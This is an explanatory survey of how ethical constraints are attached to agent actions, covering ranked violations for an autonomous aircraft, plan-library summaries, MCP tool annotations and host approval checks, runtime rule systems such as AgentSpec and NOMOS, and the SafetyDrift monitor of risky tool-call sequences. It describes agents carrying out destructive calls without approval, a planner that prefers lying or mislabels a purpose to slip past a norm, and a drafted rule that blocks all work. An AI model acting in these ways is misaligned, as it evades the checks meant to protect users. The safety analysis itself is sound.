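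| Plan | Outcomes it risks, with their ranks | Ranks in order |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) | 2, 1 |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with people (3) | 3, 1 |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left because the worst outcome of that plan has only rank 2. If it had counted violations instead, it would have continued towards the manned aircraft, since that plan has just one violation.

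In a second scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has found no safe landing site. Landing on an empty road has violations of ranks 4 and 2, and landing in a field with power lines has violations of ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1. The worst violations are equal, because both plans risk damage to critical infrastructure, which has rank 4. The agent therefore compares the plans at rank 3, where only the field has a violation, and chooses the road. A field with people in it is worse than either, because hitting people has rank 5.

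The annotations record whether a plan risks an outcome, but not how likely the outcome is or how many people it would affect, so a field with one distant walker counts the same as a crowded one. They can also be incomplete. The annotation for turning right doesn't list a collision with runway lights, although there are lights on that side too. This omission doesn't change the choice here, but the agent can't detect it.

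The rankings also differ between contexts. In the general policy, damaging the aircraft is worse than damaging property, while on the runway, damaging airport hardware is worse than damaging the aircraft. There may be good reasons for the change, but the designers have to supply them because the agent only has the numbers.

### What the model checker proved

Dennis and colleagues used *model checking*, in which a program tests whether a given statement holds in every possible run of a system. They applied it to a scenario in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require a turn to the right, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent then receives three new plans. Turning left breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2), returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4), and an emergency landing involves violations of ranks 2, 3 and 4. The agent turns left first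 and returns to base if that fails.

The model checker allowed the intruder to appear or disappear at any point, so it covered every order in which the agent might try the plans. It proved four statements, including that whenever the agent chooses a plan that risks hitting objects on the ground, every untried plan risks hitting such objects or another aircraft. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. Dennis and colleagues called this work preliminary and left open how well it scales.

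Other checks varied the plans. Dennis and Slavkovik's *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* describes one that replaced the planner with a component that generated plans with every combination of violations. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describes another that kept a fixed set of landing sites but varied which were available. It confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in.

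All these proofs take the annotations as given, and most also take the ranking as given. This matters in the runway scenario, where the printed code lists the four ranks in reverse order, presumably by mistake. With those numbers and the published comparison rule, the agent would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and a model checker would still confirm that it follows its ranking.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish between checking that a program applies its ethical rules correctly and checking that it has the right rules. They argue that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve the rules. Their example is a smart home that uses the principle of double effect. The designers gave "the lights are on" a value of −1 because lighting uses electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. When a fire broke out in the dark,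 people needed the lights to see their way out. The lights were a bad means to a good end, which the principle forbids, so the program did not evacuate the house.

Each number looks reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when the program combines them. A designer can find it by checking a specific requirement, such as that the house is always evacuated in a fire, day or night. The developers initially disagreed about how to correct the model. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making electricity use a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that the bad fact is no longer a means of escape.

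Researchers have since extended this kind of verification. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) applies model checking to systems whose actions are obligatory, permissible or forbidden. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) uses Petri nets, a mathematical notation for processes, to test ethical models that take risk into account. *Formal Raising* (2026) applies ethical checks throughout the development of an AI system, not only to its choice of plan. The system's designers can set the priorities that resolve conflicts between principles, and the system explains how it resolved each conflict.

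### How labels travel up a plan library

The aircraft's annotations describe complete plans. In many BDI libraries, however, a plan contains subgoals, and the agent chooses only later how to achieve them, so a designer can't simply list the plan's outcomes.

Visser, Thangarajah and colleagues (2015), in *Preference-based reasoning in BDI agent systems*, solved this problem for users' preferences, such as a preferred airline or class of hotel. Programmers note properties on the lowest-level plans, and a program summarises them for every plan and goal above before the agent starts work. It uses two rules:

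- A plan must achieve all its subgoals, so its summary combines its own properties with those of every subgoal.
- A goal needs only one of its plans to succeed, so its summary collects the possible values from all of them. If one plan has a property that another lacks, the program adds the value *null*, which means that the property may receive no value.

The following invented example gives the care robot some new ways to keep the ward quiet:

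```
goal  keep the ward quiet
  plan  move-patient          visit {yes}
  plan  treat-patient
    goal  calm
      plan  give-warm-drink   visit {yes}
      plan  inject-sedative   visit {yes}, drug {sedative}
```

The summary for the goal *calm* is *visit {yes}, drug {sedative, null}*. A visit to the patient is definite because both plans include one, but a sedative is only possible. The plan *treat-patient* inherits both properties, while *move-patient* involves a visit and no drug.

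If the patient would rather not have a sedative, the robot can take this into account at the top of the tree and move the patient. Without the summary, the label on *inject-sedative* would not influence the robot until it had already chosen treatment. If the warm drink then failed to calm the patient, the injection would be the only recipe left for that goal.

Visser and colleagues use the terms "necessary" and "possible" for resources. In their example, booking a holiday has a necessary cost of $190, the price of the cheapest bed and the cheapest journey. Its possible cost is $1,055, which the agent would spend if bookings failed without a refund and it had to try every alternative. Properties inherited from a subgoal also keep the subgoal's name, so a user can prefer to pay by credit card for the accommodation but not for the transport.

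This scheme has two problems when the properties are ethical. First, preferences are soft constraints, which the agent can override. It can book another airline if the user's favourite is full, but a patient who has refused sedation needs a stronger guarantee. Second, the value *null* is ambiguous in practice, because a plan that uses no drug produces the same summary as one whose programmer forgot to note the drug.

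### Values whose importance changes

Cranefield and colleagues built on this work for their meal-ordering agent. Its plans have numbers for four values, namely the user's desire, health, wealth and sustainability. Each value has a target and a current level, and the level falls over time if the agent does nothing for that value. The agent chooses the plan that minimises

Σ *salience*(*v*) × (max{*target*(*v*) − *level*(*v*), 0})², for all values *v*

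where *level*(*v*) is the level after the plan and *salience*(*v*) is how much the value matters for the current goal. Squaring makes a large shortfall count much more than a small one, while exceeding the target brings no benefit.

A value that the agent has neglected therefore becomes more important. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of someone trying to lose weight who eats cake on their birthday. Health can still affect another part of the same plan, such as whether to walk or drive to the shop. A fixed ranking like the aircraft's can't represent this balance over time. But the formula also lets a gain in one value offset a loss in another, which is acceptable when choosing a pizza but less acceptable when deciding whether to give someone an injection without consent.

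In the paper's first test, every target is 100 and all four values are equally salient. The current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The totals in this table follow from the formula and the published changes:

| Meal | Change in desire, health, wealth, sustainability | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10, +10, −7, +15 | 6,554 |
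| Toast | +5, −10, −1, +20 | 7,641 |
| Pizza from a local shop | +20, −3, −20, +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a cheaper multinational | +20, −5, −10, −5 | 11,150 |

Cranefield and colleagues report that their program chose the local pizza, but the printed formula favours the frozen meal. The published formula or numbers must therefore differ from those in the program. A user would find such a discrepancy hard to notice, since both meals seem sensible.

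The program also passes values up this plan library, by adding the values of a plan's parts to get the value of the plan. But if a designer annotates a plan directly, the program ignores all the annotations below it. In the care robot's library, a mild value on *treat-patient* would make the program ignore a severe one on *inject-sedative*, whereas the summaries of Visser and colleagues would keep both.

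These methods choose between plans, but a plan may violate a norm in only one detail. Researchers at King's College London have worked on norms that restrict individual actions within a plan, so that the agent can adapt the plan instead of abandoning it. For example, a norm might limit the dose of a sedative at night, and the care robot could keep its plan for preparing a patient for surgery but use only doses below the limit.

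### The same rule as a ban and as a cost

Whether a rule is treated as a hard or a soft constraint affects what an agent does. Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, tested this with a simulated robot that patrols the edge of a warehouse. The robot must visit enough of the cells along the walls within a limited number of moves. The rule is to avoid entering a cell that a person occupies.

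The rule can be a ban, which makes the route planner skip every occupied cell, or a cost added for entering one, much like the ethical costs in Hayashi and Satoh's HTN planner. Jones and Wray compared the two versions in one layout where the robot could easily go around people and another where it could not do so within its limit. The cycles in the table are steps of the robot's reasoning program.

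| Layout | Form of the rule | Cycles | Avoids people | Completes patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy detour | Ban | 5,055 | Yes | Yes |
| Easy detour | Surcharge of 2 | 587 | No | Yes |
| Easy detour | Surcharge of 9 | 5,915 | Yes | Yes |
| Detour too long | Ban | 3,639 | Yes, by not moving | No |
| Detour too long | Surcharge of 5 | 1,448 | No | Yes |
| Detour too long | Surcharge of 9 | 14,654 | No | Yes |

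When the robot has an easy detour, banning routes past people and giving them a high penalty lead to the same behaviour, but the ban takes less computation because the planner never considers those routes. When the detour is too long, the ban stops the robot from patrolling at all. In that layout, raising the penalty from 5 to 9 makes the planner search about ten times as long, and it still sends the robot past people.

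The right surcharge also depends on the room's layout. In the layout with the easy detour, the robot goes round people if the surcharge is above 4. In the other layout, the surcharge would have to be above 8, even if the robot had enough moves. A designer who settles on 5 after testing the robot in the first layout would therefore get a different policy in the second. Jones and Wray point out that a robot can measure how much a barrel slows it down, but has no comparable way to measure the cost of breaking a norm. They suggest that an agent without a good estimate might default to a ban.

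They also tried a compromise for each form of the rule. If the robot with the ban finds no route, it is allowed to disturb one person and plans again. This let it complete the patrol in the difficult layout after 3,913 cycles. If the robot with a low surcharge plans to disturb someone but has moves to spare, it raises the surcharge to 5 and looks for a better route. This made it avoid people in the easy layout, using 6,928 cycles.

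The relaxed ban resembles the aircraft's policy, since the robot breaks the rule only when it has no acceptable alternative. But breaking the rule is reasonable only if the patrol matters more than not disturbing people, as Jones and Wray assume in their example. If the rule protected people from injury, the robot that never moved would have made the right choice.

### Plans and combinations without labels

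An agent that compares annotated plans can consider only what the annotations cover. Nallur similarly objects that rules fixed in advance may not cover situations the designer didn't foresee. He also objects that the method of Dennis and colleagues assumes a single foreseen context and a single possible plan. He is wrong about the single plan, since the aircraft chooses among three in each scenario. But the designers do have to know every context beforehand, and the aircraft can be in only one at a time.

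Combining familiar plans in new ways can also cause harm that their annotations don't show. The language used for the aircraft's agent lets an agent pursue several intentions at once, carrying out a step of each in turn. Suppose a care robot that works this way has one plan for giving a patient a sleeping pill and another for giving a strong painkiller. Each plan may be safe on its own and have no violations in its annotation, but the two drugs together could dangerously slow the patient's breathing. The summaries of Visser and colleagues could list both drugs for a goal that needed both plans, but their rules only collect properties and can't derive a new one from a combination. Adding up scores, as Cranefield and colleagues do, wouldn't reveal the danger either if each drug had a harmless score.

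Labels on single steps work better in the warehouse than labels on whole plans. Jones and Wray's robot can assess a new route because each occupied cell carries a penalty and the planner adds up the penalties. This works as long as a route is exactly as wrong as the sum of its steps.

Dennis and colleagues propose that an aircraft in an unfamiliar context consult a software agent representing that context. The agent would receive the general principles and return the concrete outcomes that would violate them there. The aircraft would not share its ranking, but the two agents would need to understand principles such as "do not harm people" in the same way.

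Overlapping contexts could also leave the agent unable to compare some plans. Suppose one context ranks damaging a fence below injuring an animal, and another ranks damaging the same fence below breaking a flight rule. If the aircraft is in both contexts and must choose between injuring an animal and breaking the rule, neither ranking compares the two, so the agent can't decide which plan is more ethical until somebody supplies that comparison.

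## Labels on the tools of language-model agents

In the systems described so far, the designers knew every action in the plan library and had usually written the actions themselves. An agent built on a language model often uses actions written by people its designers don't know. The model receives a list of *tools*, which are functions in other programs, such as one that sends an email or deletes a file. Each tool comes with a name, a description in ordinary language and a format for the arguments. The model picks a tool that suits the user's request and fills in the arguments. The application running the model makes the call and returns the result, and the model then picks another tool or answers the user.

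A language-model agent's tools correspond to a planner's primitive actions, and its sequence of calls corresponds to the plan. But a tool has no formal preconditions or effects. Weld and Etzioni's planner could check *rm* against a constraint because someone had listed the effects of *rm*, whereas a tool's effects appear only in its written description, if at all. The model also tends to wait for the result of each call before choosing the next, much as a BDI agent does, so there may be no complete plan to test before the first step.

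The usual way to connect models to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A *server* offers tools, and a *host* is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. Since March 2025, MCP has let server developers attach labels called *annotations* to each tool.

### Four hints and their defaults

The current specification dates from July 2026. Besides a display title, it has four annotations, each of which can be true or false:

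| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value to assume if missing |
|---|---|---|
| *readOnlyHint* | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False |
| *destructiveHint* | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | True |
| *idempotentHint* | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| *openWorldHint* | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | True |

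The second and third labels matter only if the tool is not read-only. The defaults are worst-case values, so a host should treat an unannotated tool as one that may destroy things and reach the outside world. By contrast, DIARC's early list of forbidden actions let the robot take any action not on it.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tools, requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page, adds that hosts should never base decisions about using a tool on untrusted annotations. Both rules exist because a server's developer can mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. According to a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the review how an application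 could use information it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each application decide how much weight to give it. Earlier researchers rarely had this problem, because the people who labelled the actions also built the planner.

### Labels for risk

These annotations describe the risk of using a tool, not whether using it is right. A tool that opens a stranger's medical records is labeled read-only, while one that deletes spam is labeled destructive. An email tool has the same label whether the message is an apology or a lie. The annotations overlap with ethics at most where a mistake would be hard to undo.

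These labels are still the most widespread current use of properties attached to actions. The planners and robots in the earlier sections were research systems, while MCP tools are in everyday use. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 randomly drawn servers with 2,766 tools, of which 1,140 had annotations. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on all of their tools and 122 had none.

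Many of these labels reflect little thought about individual tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) recorded the annotations of 98,291 tools. For 52.8 per cent of the tools (26.0 per cent excluding the largest publisher), the server gave a value for *destructiveHint* although the tool was read-only, which made the value meaningless. On a typical server that used annotations, 79.4 per cent of the tools had the same combination of values.

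### Asking before deleting a file

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old files, and the model picks a tool called *delete_file*. The tool is marked as destructive, so the host shows the user which files the agent is about to delete and waits for approval. If the tool were marked as read-only and came from a trusted server, the host might call it without asking.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced how such decisions work in the source code of 41 open-source hosts and kits for building agents. One of them, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, skips the question only if a tool is marked as non-destructive and is also marked as either read-only or closed to the outside world. Applied to four invented tools, the rule gives these results:

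| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open world | What Codex CLI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *search_notes* | Yes | No | No | Makes the call |
| *add_note* | No | No | No | Makes the call |
| *send_email* | No | No | Yes | Asks the user |
| *delete_file* | No | Yes | No | Asks the user |

A label used in this way leaves the decision to a person, rather than forbidding the action or adding a penalty to it. The person may know things that a fixed label can't record, such as whether paper.tex has a backup.

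The word "destructive" leaves room for disagreement. The email tool's author could honestly mark it as non-destructive, because sending a message only adds something, but Yao and colleagues count every tool that can send messages as destructive. If the tool were marked non-destructive, a host that checked only *destructiveHint* would send the email without asking, although nobody can take it back.

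Most hosts don't use the destructive label. By default, 32 of the 41 have no approval step for ordinary calls, and 7 ask before ordinary calls whether or not the tool is marked as destructive, though one of these, VS Code, doesn't ask for tools marked as read-only. Another host leaves the decision to a language model. Codex CLI was the only host in which Yao and colleagues found that marking a tool as destructive changed what happened.

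They then paired a sample of 269 destructive tools with the 25 hosts that are applications. In 60.7 per cent of the pairs, the call would go ahead without an approval step. Some server developers expect the host to request approval, while kits for building agents leave that decision to the application's developer.

The share would fall to 5.4 per cent if every host asked about each tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive, as the specification's defaults suggest. The remaining cases involve destructive tools that their authors seem to have marked as safe. But for tools that looked destructive but weren't, hosts would needlessly ask the user in 82.6 per cent of pairs instead of 32.5. Users who must approve almost everything may stop reading the questions, and then their extra knowledge is of no use.

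### Rules that look at the call

An annotation belongs to the tool, so it is the same for every file that *delete_file* might delete. A written rule can also take the arguments into account. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. Their first example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger  Transfer
check    !is_to_family_member
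enforce  user_inspection
end
```

The *trigger* is the event that activates the rule, here the moment before a transfer. The *check* lists conditions that must all hold for the rule to apply, and the exclamation mark means "not". *Enforce* gives the response, which can be to ask the user, stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider. Under this rule, the agent can send money to the user's son without interruption but must ask before paying anyone outside the family.

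Each condition is a short program that can use the user's request and everything the agent has done so far. Like DIARC's norms, the rules have a context and a verdict. DIARC's planner applied its norms to a whole plan, while AgentSpec checks each step just before it happens. In one test, a simulated household robot is told to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The rule stops the robot at the last step, when it is already holding the full mug. The same rule allows pouring water onto a houseplant.

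The household tests covered ten kinds of hazard. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions, depending on the hazard. With rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight traffic scenarios once it had rules, and checking the rules took milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues also gave 750 risky instructions to an agent that writes and runs programs. They report that the rules caught over 90 per cent of the risky cases, but by their published counts the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79 per cent. The share rises to 91 per cent without two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the flaw in question. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

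Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these results show how well rules work against dangers that the rule writers already know. When they had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules from a few examples, these caught 87 per cent of the risky code and 71 per cent of the robot's hazards.

Organisations usually write their policies in prose, and turning prose into rules introduces mistakes. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model draft rules from the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. One clause required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The drafted rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two needed for authentication, so no conversation could proceed. An ordinary program that checks the rules against the list of tools repaired or rejected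 37 per cent of the drafts for the airline and 13 per cent for the shop.

With the remaining rules in force, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent at the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent at the shop. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before. The airline's policy requires customers to confirm changes. If it is read as letting them confirm several changes at once, the airline's starting figure is 36.8 per cent rather than 66.3.

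### Harm from calls that look harmless

Most of the rules above concern a single call, but a series of acceptable calls can also do harm. For example, an agent might read customer records, save notes and email a team a summary that contains private details. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) measured how often this kind of harm occurs in ordinary work. They wrote 40 tasks, ten in each of four categories, and had a Claude Sonnet model carry out each one several times in a simulated environment, for a total of 357 runs averaging about eight steps.

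After every step, they recorded the agent's situation as three values (*d*, *t*, *r*). Here *d* is the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, *t* is the most powerful capability it has used, and *r* is whether its actions can be undone. If the next step has the values (*d′*, *t′*, *r′*), the new situation is

(max(*d*, *d′*), max(*t*, *t′*), *r′*).

A run counts as a violation when an agent that has read sensitive data and used the network takes an irreversible step.

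| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| System administration | 90 | 4 (4%) |
| Fixing code | 67 | 2 (3%) |

The differences between the types of task are more informative than the rates. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their method relies mostly on which tools the agent used and does not check what an email contained. An agent that removed every private detail before sending its summary would still count as a violator, which may explain much of the 100 per cent rate. The maximum in the formula, like DIARC's record of having taken a picture, also persists too long. Under the published rules, an agent that reads a confidential file and later emails somebody about lunch has committed a violation. The rules also don't test whether each call in a run was harmless by itself.

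Dhodapkar and Pishori calculate that every agent would eventually commit a violation if it kept working without supervision, because in their model the recorded sensitivity and capability never go down and there is always some chance of moving closer to a violation. From the level just below a violation, for example, the estimated chance of committing one is 7 per cent per step, so the chance of avoiding one for *n* steps is 0.93ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. Real tasks end, however, and the tasks that involved fixing code almost always ended without a violation.

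They also compared ways of detecting violations on 72 of the runs. A language model that judged each step separately flagged 53 per cent of the runs with a violation and 38 per cent of those without one. A monitor that tracked the three values and estimated the risk of a violation within the next few steps flagged 95 per cent of the runs with a violation and 12 per cent of those without. The comparison is biased towards the monitor, because the monitor uses the same classification that defines a violation.

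Some rule systems now cover combinations of calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) introduces a language for rules about the order of calls and the state of the tools. In a case study in *ToolGuardian* (2026), an agent may query a database and may update a project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but it may not query and then update if that would put database records on the site. The developers of MCP are considering whether to allow annotations on a tool's results as well as on the tool. An email search that returned private messages could then have a different label from one that returned only newsletters.

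## One action in two subplans

The care robot's library uses *inject* in two methods, one that prepares a patient for a procedure and one that quietens the ward. Most people would judge the two injections differently, but the injections differ in several ways, and an encoding that captures one difference may miss another. It therefore helps to compare cases that differ in only one way.

In the *consent case*, the robot carries out the same plan on two days, and the patient has agreed to sedation on only one of them. In the *monitoring case*, the patient has agreed both times, but the robot watches the patient's breathing after one injection and leaves after the other. In the *purpose case*, the state and all the actions are the same and only the parent task differs.

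The original library has no pure purpose case, because *prepare-by-sedation* ends with a trip to the operating theatre. Suppose that a human porter now takes patients there and that both methods include monitoring:

```
method  prepare-by-sedation
  if      a procedure is due for patient
  do      fetch(sedative); go-to(patient);
          inject(patient, sedative); monitor(patient)

method  quiet-by-sedation
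  if      patient is noisy
  do      fetch(sedative); go-to(patient);
          inject(patient, sedative); monitor(patient)
```

If a noisy patient has a procedure due, both methods apply, and the robot does exactly the same things whichever task it has.

Some philosophers would deny that the purpose then affects whether the injection is permissible. In a 1999 article on physician-assisted suicide, Judith Jarvis Thomson finds it absurd that a doctor should have to examine her own intentions to find out whether she may give a dying patient a drug. T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that intentions usually matter much more for how we judge the agent than for what the agent may do.

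For a robot, however, the parent task also affects what happens next. Suppose the hospital cancels the procedure while the robot is on its way with the syringe. The robot has no reason to continue if it was preparing the patient, but it still does if it was quietening the ward. The patient may also have agreed to sedation only for the procedure.

### Ends and descriptions

In the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas similarly judges an act by its object, circumstances and end. The object is the kind of act, such as using one's own property or taking someone else's. The circumstances include the time, place and manner, and the end is the agent's purpose. In a plan library, the object roughly corresponds to the action's name, the circumstances to the state and neighbouring steps, and the end to the parent task.

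Aquinas holds that an act is good only if all of these factors are in order, and that a defect in any one makes it bad. Giving alms to show off is bad even though the money helps the poor. A designer who agreed with him would need a hard constraint for each factor, since adding up scores could let a good purpose make up for missing consent.

He also thinks that some kinds of act, such as picking up a straw, are neither good nor bad, but that any particular act a person performs deliberately is one or the other, if only because of its end. On this view, *go-to* needs no label in the library, but walking to the bed is already bad if the robot does it to drug someone for the sake of quiet. Some circumstances even change the kind of act, as when theft from a church becomes sacrilege. Lack of consent might likewise turn treatment into assault.

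Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), describes a man who moves his arm up and down, operates a pump, fills a house's tank with water that someone has contaminated, and poisons its residents. She argues that he performs one action with four descriptions. Each later description can explain why he is doing what the earlier one describes. Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) has a similar example, in which someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. This too is one action, but it is not intentional under the description "alerting a prowler".

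An HTN planner's task tree contains part of such a chain of descriptions. The robot injects the patient as a step in *quiet-by-sedation*, which it carries out to keep the ward quiet. Each level of the tree gives the reason for the step below it. A label on *inject* applies to the lowest description, but the moral objection is to a higher one, sedating the patient to keep the ward quiet. Unintended results, such as alerting the prowler, appear among an action's effects rather than in the tree, and only if the designer has listed them.

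Davidson also points out that people can have a reason for doing something yet do it for a different reason. In the purpose case, the robot has grounds for both methods, and only the parent task records which one led to the injection.

### Two names or an extra argument

The most direct encoding replaces *inject* with two actions, *inject-for-procedure* and *inject-for-quiet*, which have the same preconditions and effects. If the designer forbids the second, an HTN planner can no longer use *quiet-by-sedation*, provided whoever wrote the method chose the right name. A classical planner has no methods, so if its goal is a quiet ward, it will pick *inject-for-procedure*, which has the same effect and is allowed. Requiring a procedure to be due does not prevent this in the purpose case, where one is due.

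Separate names work better for consent. The action *inject-with-consent* can require consent as a precondition, and *inject-without-consent* can require its absence, so the state determines which one the planner can use. Monitoring is harder because it happens after the injection. The designer would have to merge the two steps into one action, *inject-and-monitor*, and the robot could not do anything else between them.

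Adding a purpose argument, as in *inject(patient, sedative, purpose)*, keeps a single action and lets one rule cover every drug given to keep a patient quiet. The *analyze* action in Hayashi and Satoh's planner has such an argument. But every compound task between the top of the tree and the injection has to pass the purpose down, and a classical planner can again choose whichever purpose the rules allow.

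*Explaining ethical planning using ASP* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2020) describes a self-driving car that must take its passengers to hospital, either by a slow side road or by a toll highway. At the toll, the car can present its own identity and get a fine, or present a false one and avoid it. Reaching the hospital is worth 10, using the highway 5, getting a fine −6 and lying −2.

| Plan | Total value |
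|---|---|
| Side road | 10 |
| Highway, own identity | 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 |
| Highway, false identity | 10 + 5 − 2 = 13 |

Lying has the highest total, but if a norm forbids it, the side road is best. The planner can't avoid the norm by writing the true identity in the plan, because the car would then get the fine. A purpose argument has no such effects, so the planner can give it a wrong value without penalty.

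Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, raise another objection to extra arguments. The designer must foresee every one when defining the action, and most will be irrelevant most of the time. They propose optional *aspects* instead, as in *close(door; {gently})*. An action without a given aspect leaves it unspecified, so closing the door covers both closing it gently and slamming it. One method could then use *inject(patient, sedative; {for-quiet})* without changes to the other methods. Someone must still write the aspect into the method, and do so honestly.

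### Conditions on the state and on later steps

Other encodings keep the action unchanged and make the judgement conditional. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (Jedwabny, 2021) introduces "ethical rules", which express preferences among ethically relevant features of plans. A program translates these rules into soft goals. A rule for the ward might give *inject* the feature "violates autonomy" if the patient has not consented. For monitoring, the designer could add a fact that is true if the robot has left a sedated patient unwatched, and a soft goal that this fact be false.

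*Principles2Plan*, which builds on Jedwabny's later work, gives an example that seems to involve purpose. A self-driving car may be justified in taking an unauthorised shortcut for a passenger who urgently needs medical attention, but not on a leisure trip. If the planning problem includes a fact about the passenger's condition, a rule can use it to distinguish the two trips, because each trip has a single purpose. But a ward robot's plan may cover ten tasks, and the fact that a procedure is due holds during all of them, so a rule cannot use that fact to distinguish an injection given for the procedure from one given for the sake of quiet.

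The temporal conditions of Grandi and colleagues also depend on facts. In their example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds people in its way. It can ask them to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys them. The horn is also dangerous near the operating theatre. The designer makes "dangerous" an effect of sounding the horn only if the robot is near the theatre, rather than labelling the horn itself. The robot's highest value is that "dangerous" never becomes true.

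The same device handles the consent case. The action *inject* gets the effect "sedated without consent", which occurs only if the patient has not consented, and a value requires this fact to remain false. The monitoring case needs a condition on the order of events:

always (if *sedated(p)*, then eventually *monitored(p)*)

This allows the robot to put the syringe away before it starts monitoring. It also allows the robot to wait an hour, so a careful designer would replace "eventually" with a limit on the number of steps.

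Grandi and colleagues handle urgency by changing the agent's degree of morality. Normally the blood robot's goal of arriving without delay ranks below its value of not annoying people, so it asks them to move. For an urgent delivery to an operation in progress, the designer can rank the goal above that value, but still below safety. The robot then sounds its horn, except near the operating theatre. Because the setting applies to the whole plan, a robot that delivered blood to the operation and then returned some empty bottles would sound its horn on both trips.

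### Obligations that depend on what the agent does

Claßen and Delgrande attach obligations to actions, but make them conditional on other actions. They work in the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is the history of all the actions so far. A norm has the form

δ ⇒ γ

and means that if the agent is committed to doing δ, it ought to do γ. Each side describes a single action, possibly combined with a test of the state, such as whether the patient has consented. Two variants of the arrow mean that γ should come immediately after δ or immediately before it. With the "after" variant, "inject ⇒ monitor" covers the monitoring case, but a robot that first put the syringe away would violate it.

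These norms can also state what to do once the agent has broken a rule. In a standard puzzle in the logic of obligation, Smith should not murder Jones, but if he does, he should do it gently. If Smith does murder Jones, in simpler logics it follows that he ought to murder him. Claßen and Delgrande instead calculate ranks of 0 for not murdering Jones, 1 for murdering him gently and 2 for murdering him in any other way. A planner then looks for the plan whose ranks add up to the lowest total. In the same way, a hospital could forbid sedating patients for the sake of quiet and still require the lowest dose if it happens.

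The method can penalize an action that is an exception to a rule. Suppose that people should not eat with their hands, except that they should eat pizza that way. Eating pizza by hand gets a rank of 1 and not eating at all gets 0, so an agent would do better to avoid pizza. Claßen and Delgrande mention this as a perhaps undesired consequence of the ranking system they borrowed. It could be serious in a hospital. If injections normally require a signed form but an emergency injection of adrenaline should go ahead without one, a robot would rank doing nothing as better than giving the adrenaline.

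The calculation produces a function *bad(a, s)*, which measures how bad action *a* is in situation *s*. Unlike Lindner and colleagues' single number *u(a)*, it can depend on the state and the preceding step.

### Why the sequence is not enough

A situation in this sense still contains only actions. Suppose that a test works out its verdict from the starting state *s*₀, the description of the actions γ (a different use of the letter from the one above) and the sequence of actions π:

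verdict = *f*(*s*₀, γ, π)

In the purpose case, all three inputs are the same for both tasks, so any function *f* gives both the same verdict. Grandi and colleagues define the values that a plan satisfies by exactly these three inputs. The means-to-an-end test of Lindner and colleagues also considers the goal, but if sedation counts as a harm, the test doesn't distinguish the two injections, because sedation is a means both to preparing the patient and to quieting the ward.

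To detect the difference, a system must either examine the task tree or change the sequence so that it records the purpose. *HTN Planning with Preferences* (Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith, 2009) presents an automatic way to make that change, though for users' preferences rather than ethics. In its example, a traveller wants to pay for a rental car with one credit card, because it includes free collision cover, and for a flight with another, because it earns travel points. The action is paying in both cases, but the preferred card depends on the parent task.

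They first considered writing preferences into the methods, but a method can serve several tasks. If both tasks in the care robot's library used the compound task *sedate(patient)*, any preference written into the method for *sedate* would be the same for both purposes.

Instead, a program adds a marker action at the beginning and end of the methods for each task that a preference mentions. For a task *t*, these markers switch a fact called *executing-t* on and off. Another fact, *occ-a*, is true just after the action *a*. A ban on sedating people to keep the ward quiet could then read:

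```
(always (not (and (executing-keep-quiet)
                  (occ-inject))))
```

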